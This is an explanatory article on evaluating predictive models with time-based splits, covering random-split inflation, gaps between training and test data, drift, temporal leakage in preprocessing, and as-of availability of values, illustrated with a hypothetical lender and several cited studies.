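# Splitting data by time to evaluate predictive models: gaps, and fixed, growing and sliding training windows

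## Why a model meant for the future is tested on a later period

Temporal splitting tests a predictive model by fitting it to earlier records and measuring its errors on later ones. The common alternative is a random split, which divides the records into two groups without regard to date. A bank that forecasts defaults and a shipping line that forecasts fuel consumption both apply their models to cases that arise after training has ended. A random split does not reproduce that situation because of two separate properties of dated records. Records close together in time resemble each other, and the conditions that produce them change over time.

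### Records, labels and scores

A record is a row of data about one case at one date. It holds inputs, which are the facts the model may use, such as the size of a loan. A labelled record also holds the outcome, or label, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Training means adjusting a model until its predictions fit the labels of a set of records, called the training set.

A model can fit its training set well and still predict poorly on other records. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a documentation page for a software library, describes the extreme case of a model that repeats the labels of its training records, which would score perfectly on those records and fail on all others. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, compares this to a student who memorises the answers to past exams. Analysts therefore keep some records, called the test set, out of training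 and score the finished model on them.

The score is usually an average loss, where a loss is a number for how wrong one prediction was. Under squared loss, a 10% forecast of default has a loss of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if the loan defaults and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't. The analyst wants to know the expected loss on the records the model will be used on. Those records do not exist yet, so the analyst uses the test error as an estimate. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the model is already fixed when the analyst scores it, so the problem is only that of estimating an average from a sample.

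That holds if the sample is fair. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* calls the independence of the test records from the training records the "warranty" of the estimate. If an analyst tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the lowest test error, the chosen model is no longer independent of the test records, so such choices should be made on a separate validation set, which is also kept out of training.

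The full condition is that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). According to the scikit-learn documentation, this means that all the records come from the same process and that the process has no memory of the records it has already produced. The condition rarely holds in practice, according to the same page. Both parts tend to fail for dated records.

### A lender with 48 months of loans

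A hypothetical lender has kept 48 monthly snapshots of its loans, numbered 1 to 48. Snapshot 20 has one record for each open loan, showing its state at the end of month 20, so a two-year loan has about 24 records across the snapshots. At each snapshot, the lender wants to predict which loans will default within the next 3 months. It learns and records the outcomes 1 month after those 3 months end, and it retrains the model every 3 months.

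Here is the time line of a single record, the one for some particular loan at snapshot 20:

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to the end of 20 | The inputs take their values: balance, interest rate, age of the loan, late payments so far |
| End of 20 | Prediction time: the model gives a probability of default |
| 21, 22, 23 | Label horizon: the loan defaults in one of these months, or it does not |
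| 24 | Label delay: the lender records the outcome, and the record becomes usable for training |

Prediction time is when the model must give its answer for a record. The label horizon is the period after prediction time in which events determine the outcome (3 months here), and the label delay is the further time until the lender has that outcome on file (1 month). A record from snapshot 20 therefore can't be used for training until month 24, so a careful test skips some records between the training data and the test data.

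### What a random split measures

Suppose the lender shuffles all its records, trains on 80% of them and tests on the other 20%. Every month then has records in both the training and test sets. When the model scores a loan from snapshot 20, it has already trained on other loans from snapshot 20, many records from snapshot 45 and, more often than not, the same loan at snapshots 19 and 21.

The resulting test error estimates how well the model fills in missing records from a period that the lender otherwise has on file. This would be the right test if the lender had lost one file in five and wanted to reconstruct the missing outcomes. But the lender must use data through month 48 to predict what happens from month 49 on, with no records from that later period.

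Random splits are therefore not flawed in themselves, and neither is cross-validation, in which the analyst tests in several rounds, each time holding out a different part of the data and training on the rest. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved that cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the error if the held-out records have the same statistical relation to their training data as the records to be predicted have to theirs. Informally, the training data must be no more informative about the held-out record than they will be about the real target.

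Cross-validation can be valid for correlated data, contrary to a common belief. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of data that fall into clusters, such as several observations from each of many cities. If the task is to predict new observations from the same cities under the same conditions, an ordinary random split gives an unbiased estimate of prediction error despite the correlation. If the data come from one point in time and the predictions are for the same cities at another, the city-level effects may have changed, and the ordinary estimate no longer applies. Every month, the lender likewise has to predict for a time other than the one its data come from.

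### Dependence: the neighbour that gives the answer away

Many of the lender's records are dependent, meaning that knowing one helps to predict another. A loan that defaults in month 23 is labeled "default" at snapshots 20, 21 and 22, because month 23 is within 3 months of each. These three records describe the same event and have nearly the same balance, rate and payment history. If the random split puts snapshot 21 in the test set, the chance that snapshots 20 and 22 are both there too is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the other 96% of cases, the training set contains at least one near copy of the test record with the same label.

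A flexible model can exploit this by recognising the loan, which turns out to be easy. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) paired mortgage records 6 to 18 months apart and trained a classifier to judge whether both came from the same mortgage. Its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random true pair above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing) was 1.000. When Hendel drew the false partner from the mortgages most similar to the first, the AUC was still 0.998. A score that depends on this kind of recognition doesn't show how well the model will predict defaults in month 50, because at month 48 there are no labelled records of those defaults to recognise.

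When records are closely spaced in time, a random split can make a model that fails on later data look nearly perfect. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) uses records taken every second aboard a Canadian icebreaker. A random split of these records puts the moments just before or after almost every test record in the training set, so the score measures interpolation within conditions already in the training data. One model's R² (1 is a perfect fit, and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average) was 0.99 with a random split and −0.36 with a split in time order. The effect is not always this large. For models that predict clicks on advertisements, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports that a random split gave a higher ranking score than testing on one future day, but almost the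 same score as testing on another.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, derived a bound on how much the leak from later training data can shift the expected loss on a test record. The shift is at most 2M·β(δ), where M is the largest possible loss, δ is the time from the test record to the nearest later training record, and β(δ) measures how far the past is from being independent of whatever comes δ steps later. The bound depends on how far away the later data is, but not on how much of it there is.

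If the records are independent of one another, β is 0 and shuffling does no harm. If the dependence between records fades quickly over time, leaving out training records close to the test period can make the leak negligible. Li illustrated this on pure noise, which no model can predict. Each label was the sum of the next 20 steps, so neighbouring labels shared most of their content. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.32 in a shuffled test and 0.004 in a test on unbroken blocks that had as much later data in training.

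### Drift: the conditions that had not yet arrived

Drift is change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and outcome. Data without drift are stationary, meaning their statistical properties stay the same from one period to the next.

The effect of drift is easier to isolate when the records are independent. Suppose that every record belongs to a different borrower, that each outcome is an independent draw, and that the default rate is 2% for snapshots 1 to 36 and 6% from snapshot 37 on. A random split puts about four fifths of the late records into the training set. Any model with an input that changes over time, such as the unemployment rate, can then fit the 6% rate for the late months, so its test error looks fine. If the lender instead trains on snapshots 1 to 36 and tests on 37 to 48, the model forecasts about 20 defaults per 1,000 loans when 60 occur. The lender would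 have made the same error by using the model to forecast defaults in those months.

Leaving out the records next to the test period would not help here, because neighbouring records are already independent of each other. Any training record from after month 36 carries the new rate, however far it lies from the record under test. In Li's terms, β is zero at every distance, so the bound above still holds but gives the analyst no useful protection. Such a test measures, in Li's phrase, "could this model family have fitted that era", but the lender needed to know whether a model could have forecast it.

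A random split also hides drift. The training and test sets are both random samples from the same pooled 48 months, so their distributions match no matter how much the months differ from one another. The "identically distributed" part of i.i.d. therefore holds between the training set and the test set, even though it may be badly wrong between the training set and month 49.

The remedy for drift is a forward test, in which all training data precede all test data, whereas the remedy for dependence is a gap between the two. If the lender's data were stationary and the dependence between records faded quickly, it could train on records from both sides of the test period, leaving a gap on each side, and so have more training data. But loan books pass through recessions and changes in lending policy, so the lender also has to train only on records from before the test period.

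The score from a forward test reflects one or two real changes, but the test does not remove drift, and month 49 may not differ from month 48 in the way that month 37 differed from month 36. Dive into Deep Learning states that once the distribution may shift between training and testing, nothing follows about performance on new data without some further assumption. A forward test relies on the assumption that the future will differ from the past roughly as much as the recent past differed from what came before it. That assumption can fail, but it is much weaker than assuming no change at all.

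### Temporal leakage and data leakage

The lender's random split is an example of what analysts call leakage. Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that the modeller could not legitimately use. They recommend first stating the modelling goal, since what counts as legitimate depends on it, and then keeping the data for learning separate from the data for predicting. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe leakage by its effect, a spurious relation between inputs and outcome that comes from how someone collected, sampled or prepared the data and that will be missing from the cases the claim is about. They found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and regard that as a lower bound.

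Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage. Four involve poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preparing the data on both sets together, choosing inputs using both sets, and having duplicates across them. A fifth is the use of an illegitimate input, such as blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. The other three involve a test set that does not represent the cases of interest: temporal leakage, dependence between training and test records, and biased sampling of the test set.

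Kapoor and Narayanan use "temporal leakage" narrowly, for test data that are older than the training data. A wider definition is more useful for work with dated records. In this sense, temporal leakage is the use, in training or in the inputs, of information that would not have existed or been available at prediction time. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which presents a software package for biomedical data, gives the term much the same scope. Its examples include an input measured in the laboratory after prediction time and preparation steps that use future observations.

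Inputs that contain future information can distort a test as much as a bad split. *A taxonomy for detecting and preventing temporal data leakage* (Mishra, Rangari and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict, before a software build runs, whether it will succeed. Earlier work had used inputs such as the build's duration and the number of failed tests, which exist only once the build has finished. Removing such inputs lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.73% on one of the paper's two datasets and hardly changed it on the other. The lender would make the same mistake if it used a "date of last contact" field that its collections staff overwrite after a default. A subtler mistake would be to rescale loan balances by their average over all 48 months, since nobody knew that average at month 20. Some leakage does not involve time, such as when a duplicate record appears in both the training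 and test sets.

Dependence between training and test records is harder to judge, because it is not always leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception when the claim is about data with the same dependence. A forward test can have records from the same loan in both the training and test sets. In Hendel's mortgage data, 75% of loans had records on both sides of a cut by date. The exception covers the lender, which will keep scoring loans whose earlier records are in the training set. A model meant only for new applicants would need a test that also holds out whole loans.

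The lender may then train on a loan's earlier record only if its outcome was on file when the prediction was made. To test a prediction made at snapshot 20, it may use the same loan's record from snapshot 10, whose outcome was on file by month 14, but not the one from snapshot 19, whose outcome arrived only in month 23.

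## How much a random split inflates the score

Li's noise experiment, two of whose results appear above, compares five ways of testing the same model on invented data with nothing in it to predict. Any skill the model appears to have must therefore come from the test itself. With real data, nobody can say exactly how much of a model's test score is false, because its accuracy on future records is unknown.

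### A test whose right answer is zero

Li drew 3,000 independent random numbers to simulate an investment's returns over 3,000 steps. The outcome to predict at each step is the sum of the next 20 returns. The inputs are four moving averages of past returns, in which the weight of a return halves every 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Past returns don't help predict later ones, so no model can have real skill. Li used a nearest-neighbour model, which forecasts the outcome of the training record with the most similar inputs. The score is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, averaged over eight repetitions with new random numbers.

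| Test | Procedure | Correlation (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | Train on a random 80% of records and test on the other 20%, in five rounds | +0.318 ± 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | Test on one unbroken fifth of the series and train on the rest, in five rounds | +0.004 ± 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold | As contiguous 5-fold, but delete 20 training records on each side of the test block | 0.000 ± 0.012 |
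| Growing forward test | Test on ten successive blocks in the second half; train on everything up to 20 steps before each | +0.017 ± 0.015 |
| Last-fifth hold-out | Train once on the earlier records, skip 20 steps, test on the last 20% | +0.044 ± 0.028 |

The standard error is roughly how much the average would differ in another eight repetitions. The shuffled result is 26 standard errors above the true value, while the other four results are within two of it.

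The hold-out has the largest standard error because it tests on the fewest records. Its 600 test records contain only about 30 non-overlapping stretches of 20 returns. A standard error of 0.028 over eight repetitions implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 between single runs, so even without leakage, roughly one hold-out in three would show a correlation beyond ±0.08 on pure noise.

The false skill in the shuffled test requires both slowly changing inputs and overlapping outcomes. Because the inputs change slowly, the training record most similar to record 1,000 is often record 999 or 1,001. Records 1,000 and 1,001 each add up 20 returns and share 19 of them, which gives their outcomes a correlation of 0.95. For records d steps apart, the correlation is (20 − d)/20 when d ≤ 20. The model can therefore predict a record's outcome well by copying its neighbour's. The lender's records have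 both properties. For example, the loan that defaulted in month 23 had nearly identical records at snapshots 20, 21 and 22.

To find out how close a training record must be to a test record to inflate the score, Li deleted all training records within a certain number of steps before or after each test record, then widened the range.

| Steps deleted on each side | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.340 |
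| 2 | +0.134 |
| 4 | +0.071 |
| 6 | +0.040 |
| 8 | +0.023 |
| 10 | +0.012 |
| 12 | +0.004 |
| 14 | 0.000 |

With nothing deleted, the model trains on every record except the one under test. It scores slightly higher than in the shuffled 5-fold test, where about a fifth of the neighbours are missing from the training set. A correlation of 0.34 is about what the model would get if it copied an adjacent record 36% of the time and an unrelated one otherwise (0.36 × 0.95 = 0.34).

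Deleting two steps on each side removes about 60% of the false skill, and by 14 steps none is left. This is sooner than the overlap alone would suggest, because outcomes 15 steps apart still share 5 of their 20 returns and have a correlation of 0.25. But the model can exploit the overlap only if it can identify the right neighbour. After 15 steps, the fastest moving average has replaced seven eighths of its content, so the model can no longer distinguish a record at that distance from the other 3,000. A model with slower inputs would probably need a wider deleted zone, up to the full 20 steps.

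The sweep also shows why contiguous 5-fold does so well. Contiguous 5-fold trains on as much later data as the shuffled test does, but only test records near the edge of a block have close neighbours in the training set. The five blocks have four boundaries between them, with 14 exposed records on either side of each, so 112 of the 3,000 records are exposed, or less than 4%.

Li's series has no drift, so the experiment measures only the effect of dependence. Real records usually have both.

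### Shared days and shared commits

A random split can inflate the score even when neighbouring records are separate cases. In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of next-day rain on 618,650 daily records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh, from 1948 to 2014. One of their models was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its only inputs were the station and the date, so it should learn the seasons and little else. With a random split, it had an AUC of 0.889 at telling wet days from dry ones. When they trained it on the years up to 1999 and tested it on the years from 2005, the AUC was 0.835. A simple table of long-run averages for each station and day of the year did better, at 0.859.

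The random split leaked information between stations. Rain tends to fall at many stations on the same day, and a random split puts about 80% of the other stations' records for a test day into the training set. Decision trees can single out individual dates, so the forest could learn which days had been wet. To check this, Alve and colleagues gave another tree-based model the average rainfall at all the other stations on the day to be forecast, which no forecaster could know in advance. This raised its forward AUC from 0.849 to 0.921. Without that input, the same model got an AUC of 0.867 from a random split, so the split gave it part of the same information.

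The effect nearly disappeared when the random forest also had recent rainfall as an input. It then scored 0.883 with a random split and 0.879 on later years. An analyst who saw only the random-split scores would have concluded that station and date alone (0.889) forecast tomorrow's rain better than recent observations do.

The gap of 0.004 somewhat understates the difference, because the later years were easier to forecast. The table of averages scored 0.847 with the random split and 0.859 on the later years, so the forest's lead over it shrank from 0.036 to 0.020. Raw scores from two splits differ partly because the test records differ. Scoring a simple reference forecast on each set of test records is an easy way to notice this.

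Records can also share a fate because they share an origin. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied how long lines of code last in 120 software projects. One model used facts known when a developer wrote a line to predict how soon someone would remove it, where removal means deleting the line along with its whole file or with more than twenty lines of that file. The score was concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model ranks in the right order, for which guessing gives 0.5. Gurov kept the model and the lines the same and changed only how the lines were divided:

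| Division into training and test lines | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By commit (the batch of changes that added the line) or by directory | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

Splitting by file is stricter than shuffling single lines, but it still inflated the score by 0.11. The leak remained when only lines within the same project were compared, with a concordance of 0.71 when splitting by file and 0.61 when splitting forward in time. Gurov became suspicious when an early version of the model reached an AUC of 0.92, which nothing else in the study could explain.

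The training and test lines had related outcomes, although no input to the model contained later information. Gurov first attributed this to bulk deletion. Of the lines that developers wrote in one half-year and deleted within a year, 44% were removed in the 100 largest deletions. But when Gurov kept all the lines of each deletion on the same side of the split, concordance fell only to 0.77. Gurov now thinks the main cause is that some training and test lines were added in the same commit. Such lines have the same context and similar prospects, and a split by file puts some of them in training and others in the test. The two explanations are hard to separate because two thirds of the lines that are added in one commit and later deleted are also deleted together in one commit.

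The leak was smaller, about 0.06, for local revisions, in which a developer changes at most twenty lines of a file. Over five cutoff dates from July 2022 to July 2024, forward concordance for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were deleting code, while for local revisions it stayed between 0.70 and 0.76. The 0.72 in the table above is the top of the range for removal, so a forward test on a less favourable half-year would have made the leak look much larger. The spread between dates for removal (0.17) was larger than the leak.

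### The size of the effect on ordinary datasets

Studies like these tend to come from people who found a leak, so they are a poor guide to how large the effect usually is. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured many kinds of leakage on 2,047 public binary classification datasets. Very few of them could be used to study time. Roth found 129 with time-related column names, of which 92 were currency price series, 23 had columns that did not give a real time order, and only 14 had genuine timestamps.

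Comparing random cross-validation directly with a forward test would have overstated the inflation from random splitting, because a growing window starts with little data. Suppose the lender divides its 48 monthly snapshots into six 8-month blocks and tests on each of the last five. Ignoring the gap between training and test data, its model trains on 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 months, an average of 24. In 5-fold cross-validation, every model trains on the equivalent of about 38 months. The smaller training sets would lower the forward score even if the order of the records made no difference.

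Roth therefore added a size-matched random control, which shuffles the records and runs the same rounds as the forward test, with the same number of training records in each. If the lender's AUC is 0.80 in ordinary cross-validation, 0.78 in the control and 0.75 in the forward test, 0.02 of the difference comes from the smaller training sets and 0.03 from keeping the records in time order.

On the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, the part due to time order averaged 0.023 of AUC and was positive in 8. It averaged 0.002 on the datasets with spurious time columns and −0.006 on the currency series. Roth included the currency series as a check because their prices should have no time pattern to exploit. For comparison, the AUC of a random forest typically varied by about 0.003 when Roth changed only the random numbers used in training.

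The average of 0.023 comes from few datasets, and the credit card fraud dataset may account for much of it. The effect for that dataset was 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 records but 0.013 on the full 284,000. If the average uses the subsample figure, that dataset contributes more than a third of it, and using the full-data figure instead would lower the average to about 0.015. The effect was 0.03 for an electricity market and 0.02 for road safety.

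The same study also measured other kinds of leakage. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores inflated AUC by 0.040 on average, and in 92% of the datasets. Rescaling the inputs with averages from the whole dataset, which textbooks warn against, changed AUC by less than 0.005. So on these public datasets, ignoring time distorted AUC more than careless rescaling did, but less than choosing a model on the test set. Roth does not treat 0.023 as an upper limit, because working systems often have overlapping outcomes or inputs that look ahead, and the benchmark collections hold few such cases.

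The inflation was also modest in advertising. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had an AUC of 0.7455 with a random split and 0.7320 on the day after training. Across three models and three random seeds, the random split's AUC was 0.0135 to 0.0163 higher. For another training period, the difference was almost zero on the next day but 0.009 to 0.019 on test days two and three days later. The choice of days can therefore make a random split look harmless or misleading, even with the same data and models.

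A random split inflates the score only slightly when the inputs do not let a model identify the moment or case under test and when conditions change slowly. The inflation can be very large for records taken a second apart, as in the icebreaker study described earlier.

### Why a forward score is lower

Roth's control removes the effect of training size but does not separate the effects of dependence and drift. If near copies produced the higher score, the lender's model was never that good at predicting new outcomes. If drift lowered the forward score, the model may have been that good for its own period, and newer data might restore some of its accuracy.

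The lender could separate these causes by training three models on the same number of records and testing them on the same loans at snapshots 37 to 39. For the first model, it draws training records at random from everything else in the 48 months. For the second, it excludes the tested loans and every snapshot fewer than four months from the test snapshots, and the fall in AUC shows how much the near copies raised the score. For the third, it also excludes everything after snapshot 33, and the further fall shows how much knowledge of later conditions raised it. Because the test records are always the same, a hard or easy test period cannot distort the comparison.

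The age of the training data is another cause. Analysts often reserve the latest records before the test period for validation, so the model learns from older ones. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test period later than all other data and changed only how the earlier records were divided into training and validation sets. Dividing them at random produced better models than reserving the latest records, partly because the training data then reached closer to the test period. Some of the shortfall in a forward score can therefore come from withholding recent data that the lender would use in practice.

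### Inflation changes which model wins

A random split can change which model looks best, because flexible models gain more from leakage than rigid ones do. Roth measured this by copying test records into the training set. When 10% of the records were duplicates, the standardised inflation was smallest for naive Bayes and logistic regression, which cannot memorise single records. It was larger for boosted trees (trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) and random forests, and largest for nearest-neighbour models and unrestricted decision trees.

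In the icebreaker study, the ranking of the models reversed under a time-ordered split. Chittamuru and colleagues found that the R² of boosted trees fell from 0.98 with a random split to −0.10 in time order. The random forest did even worse, while linear models improved. Ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, had a lower error than both tree-based models in every time-ordered comparison. A ship-physics formula fitted to the vessel's data also beat every tuned tree-based model that had the same inputs.

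An earlier study, *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024), showed a milder version of this on eight industry datasets, one of them on loan defaults. The researchers compared three splits by time with three random splits, keeping the numbers of training, validation and test records the same so that training size could not explain any difference. They trained each of four models 15 times on every split, changing only the random starting point. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on the time splits than on the random ones for most of the datasets, and the ranking of the models changed on some. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may cope less well with drift or may exploit leakage in random splits, but their experiment does not show which.

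Scores also varied more between the 15 training runs when the test data came from a later period, most clearly for house prices, delivery times and shopping offers. A difference between two models that looks reliable with a random split may therefore be smaller than the variation between runs when they are tested on later data, and an analyst needs more runs to tell the models apart.

Published rankings are hard to recheck with a forward test. Rubachev and colleagues reviewed 100 datasets commonly used to compare models for tabular data. They judged that 53 might drift because their records were collected over time, but only 15 came with the timestamps that a forward test requires.

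## Establishing what was known at each prediction

Splitting records by date doesn't ensure that their values were available on those dates. A timestamp usually gives the date that a record describes, and someone may have computed or corrected the inputs months later. If the lender trains on snapshots 1 to 33 and tests on snapshots 37 to 39, a row for snapshot 37 can still hold a value that nobody had before month 40.

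Hospital data can easily give a model information that was not available at the time of the prediction. In MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of hospital stays, diagnosis codes have no timestamps, and staff typically assign them when the patient leaves. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), which predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a stay, therefore leaves the codes out. A second check found that the study's previous version had used a worse input, the total length of the stay, which is unknown until the stay ends and tends to be greater for patients who die.

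Outcomes can come from the wrong time as well. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) reports that in one chest X-ray dataset, all of a patient's images are labeled with the diagnoses from a single hospital admission, the one listed last in the file. As a result, 36% of the images have diagnoses from their own admission, 32% from an earlier one, and 32% from a later one. Sorting the images by date would not correct the mismatched labels.

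### Preprocessing that reads ahead

Preprocessing turns raw data into model inputs, and several of its routine steps use later values to compute earlier ones. Suppose a borrower stops paying a loan in month 21 and defaults in month 23. At the end of month 20 the loan looks healthy, but the lender did not collect a credit score that month.

| Step | Raw data | Snapshot 20, computed with hindsight | Snapshot 20, as known at the time |
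|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing credit score | 700 at snapshot 19, 540 at snapshot 21 | 620 (midpoint) | 700 (last value carried forward) |
| Smooth days overdue over 3 months | 0 up to snapshot 20, then 30 | 10 (average of 19 to 21) | 0 (average of 18 to 20) |
| Worst arrears on the loan, in days | 0 up to snapshot 20, then 30 and 60, and 90 at default | 90 (whole life of the loan) | 0 (so far) |
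| Compare the balance with the average | Balance 10,000; average balance 10,000 up to snapshot 36 and 14,000 after | 1,000 below average (all 48 snapshots) | Equal to the average |

If the row for snapshot 20 is built with hindsight, it already shows the loan's falling score and bad payment record. A model trained on such rows learns to rely on these signs. It also does well in a forward test, because the test rows contain the same signs. When the model makes a prediction at month 48, the signs are missing because months 49 to 51 have not happened yet.

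Roth's results suggest that the mistake in the last row is the mildest, because one average shared by all records reveals little about any single loan. It is also easy to avoid, as in Korkmaz's package, which computes the values that fill in missing data and the scaling constants from each round's training records, then applies them unchanged to the test records.

Hossain and Gani (2026), in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, measured the effect of such steps. They studied meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet, each of which drains quickly, drains slowly, refreezes or disappears under snow by the end of the season. To see how early each outcome becomes predictable, they cut off the satellite series of 1,000 lakes at each of 14 dates between May 1 and December 31 and trained a new model for each date.

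Researchers usually fill gaps in these series from the observations on both sides, smooth with a centred window and rescale by statistics of the whole season. With a centred window of 12 days, the value two days before a lake drains includes data from several days after it drains. Hossain and Gani instead carried the last observation forward, averaged over the 12 days ending on the day being computed, and rescaled by the mean and standard deviation up to that day. The trailing average, however, reacts about six days late to a sudden change. Days before a lake's first observation have no earlier value to carry forward, and filling them from later observations would use future data again, so Hossain and Gani used fixed constants there.

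The score is the share of lakes classified correctly, averaged over the four outcomes. The usual preparation never beat the past-only version by more than 1.3 percentage points, and in mid-May the past-only version was ahead by as much as 3.4 points. Using later data gained little here, perhaps because many lakes take weeks or months to settle while the smoothing window extends only six days ahead. The lender should not count on the same result, because its centred average extends one month ahead, a third of the label horizon.

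Inputs that need the whole season also delay predictions. Some lake classifiers use October observations, so they can't run before October 15. Hossain and Gani's models could meet their accuracy target for identifying rapid drainage by July 15, 92 days earlier.

### Values revised after publication

An input can be correct and carry the right date, yet differ from the number a forecaster saw at the time. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, give the example of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2022. The government first published −1.4%, then −1.5% a month later and −1.6% in its third estimate. Even the unemployment rate, which the lender might well use as an input, can be revised after it is first published. US statisticians have revised 58% of the monthly unemployment rates since 2000, and nearly all the payroll figures.

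ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps every published version of such figures and its release date. Agyekum and Obese apply an "as-of" rule, under which a forecast made at time τ uses the newest version released at or before τ. They forecast US inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead with eight models, once with the figures available at each forecast date and once with today's figures. Accuracy differed little between the two runs, and almost none of the differences were larger than chance would produce. Both runs used the final inflation figure as the outcome, so the comparison covers only revisions to the inputs.

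Company databases often do not keep old versions of records. If the lender's staff correct a month-20 balance in month 30 and overwrite the original, no rule applied later can recover the balance the model would have used before then.

### The date to sort by

A record can have several dates, and the choice of which one to split on changes what the test measures. In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict whether a clinical trial will have a high rate of dosing errors before it starts. They had 42,112 trials from a US registry, all completed or terminated. At first they planned to sort the trials by start date, train on the oldest 70%, validate on the next 15% and test on the latest 15%.

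Sorting the trials by start date would have filled the later sets with short trials, because only the short ones among recently started trials had finished when the researchers collected the data. Short trials tend to enrol fewer people. The researchers sorted by completion date instead, which made enrolment in the three sets more alike.

The lender would have the same problem if it predicted, when granting a two-year loan, whether the borrower would ever default, and kept only closed loans in its data. Suppose it granted 100 loans in month 40. By month 48, three have defaulted, seven have been repaid early and 90 are still open. The default rate among the closed loans is 30%, which is useless as an estimate for all 100. Predicting default within a fixed horizon of 3 months avoids this, because every outcome is known after the same delay.

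Sorting trials by completion date is a problem because that date is unknown when the model must make its prediction. Suppose a test trial ran from 2015 to 2022 and a training trial ran from 2018 to 2020. Sorting by completion date puts the training trial first, even though the model was supposed to predict the test trial's outcome in 2015, before the training trial had begun. The test therefore lets the model learn from outcomes that came years after the prediction, so the reported AUC of 0.862 may be somewhat too high.

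A stricter design would keep the start date as the prediction time and include a training trial only if its results were out by then. It would also end the test period early enough for the long trials to have finished. If trials can take seven years and the data stop in 2025, the last test trials would have started in 2018. The test would be clean, but the model would be several years out of date. Sorting by completion date keeps the recent trials but introduces a leak of unknown size.

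### Storing the time at which each value became available

The general remedy is to store, beside every input and every label, the time at which it became available. At each prediction, the analyst admits only values that were available by then. If a(x) is the time at which value x became available, t is the prediction time and Δ is the time needed to process the data, the condition is a(x) ≤ t − Δ. For a prediction at the end of month 20, with Δ close to zero, the lender's records might look like this:

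| Value | Available | Admit? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan balance at the end of month 20 | End of month 20 | Yes |
| Unemployment rate for month 19, first release | Month 20 | Yes |
| Unemployment rate for month 20 | Month 21 | No |
| Outcome for snapshot 16 | Month 20 | Yes, for training |
| Outcome for snapshot 17 | Month 21 | No |

A study of electricity trading shows that these times can't be reliably derived from a record's own date. In Great Britain, traders must submit their bids in the main auction by 09:50 on the day before delivery, and they rely on forecasts that a data vendor computes from weather models. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, examined the timestamps of 128,656 such forecasts. The archive labels each forecast with its issue time, the time the weather model started. The vendor publishes the forecast about 3 to 7 hours later, and its values keep changing for up to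 about 2.7 more hours.

The vendor usually published the 06:00 UTC forecast from GFS, an American weather model, at about 09:33 UTC. In winter the auction closes at 09:50 UTC, so traders had the forecast 17 minutes before the deadline. In summer British clocks run an hour ahead of UTC and the auction closes at 08:50 UTC, 43 minutes before publication. A query for the latest forecast with an issue time before the deadline returned a forecast that traders did not yet have on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. An analyst who checked only the winter would have found almost nothing wrong. Even when the forecast was published in time, the archived numbers may differ from what traders saw, because the archive keeps only final values and the forecast became final at about 11:13 UTC.

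Alfalah compared the forecasts that this query returns with those that were already final at the deadline. The query's forecasts ranged from 9% less accurate to 24% more accurate, depending on the weather model, auction, season and quantity. Using forecasts that were not yet final at the deadline can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. The 06:00 demand forecasts were the most accurate of the day and the midnight ones the least, so which forecast the query returned mattered more than how recent it was.

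Using recorded release times is safer than assuming a fixed delay, because delays can change. For the 06:00 forecast from a German weather model, the delay grew from 2.68 hours in late 2021 to 3.20 hours in late 2026. In 2026 the forecast came out after the summer deadline almost every day. The processing time Δ also matters. In earlier summers the same forecast came out about 4 minutes before the deadline, so a trader who needed 5 minutes to act had to use one that was six hours older.

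When a value has no recorded time, the analyst can drop it, as the intensive-care study did with diagnosis codes, or assign it the latest plausible time. *TWICE* (2026), which models the course of intensive-care patients, does the latter, placing diagnoses at discharge. It also reports that 10.15% of hospital notes have a recorded time earlier than their creation. Moving every note to its filing time lowered the average AUC only from 0.8444 to 0.8434. The model received only each note's type, not its text, so a large effect was unlikely.

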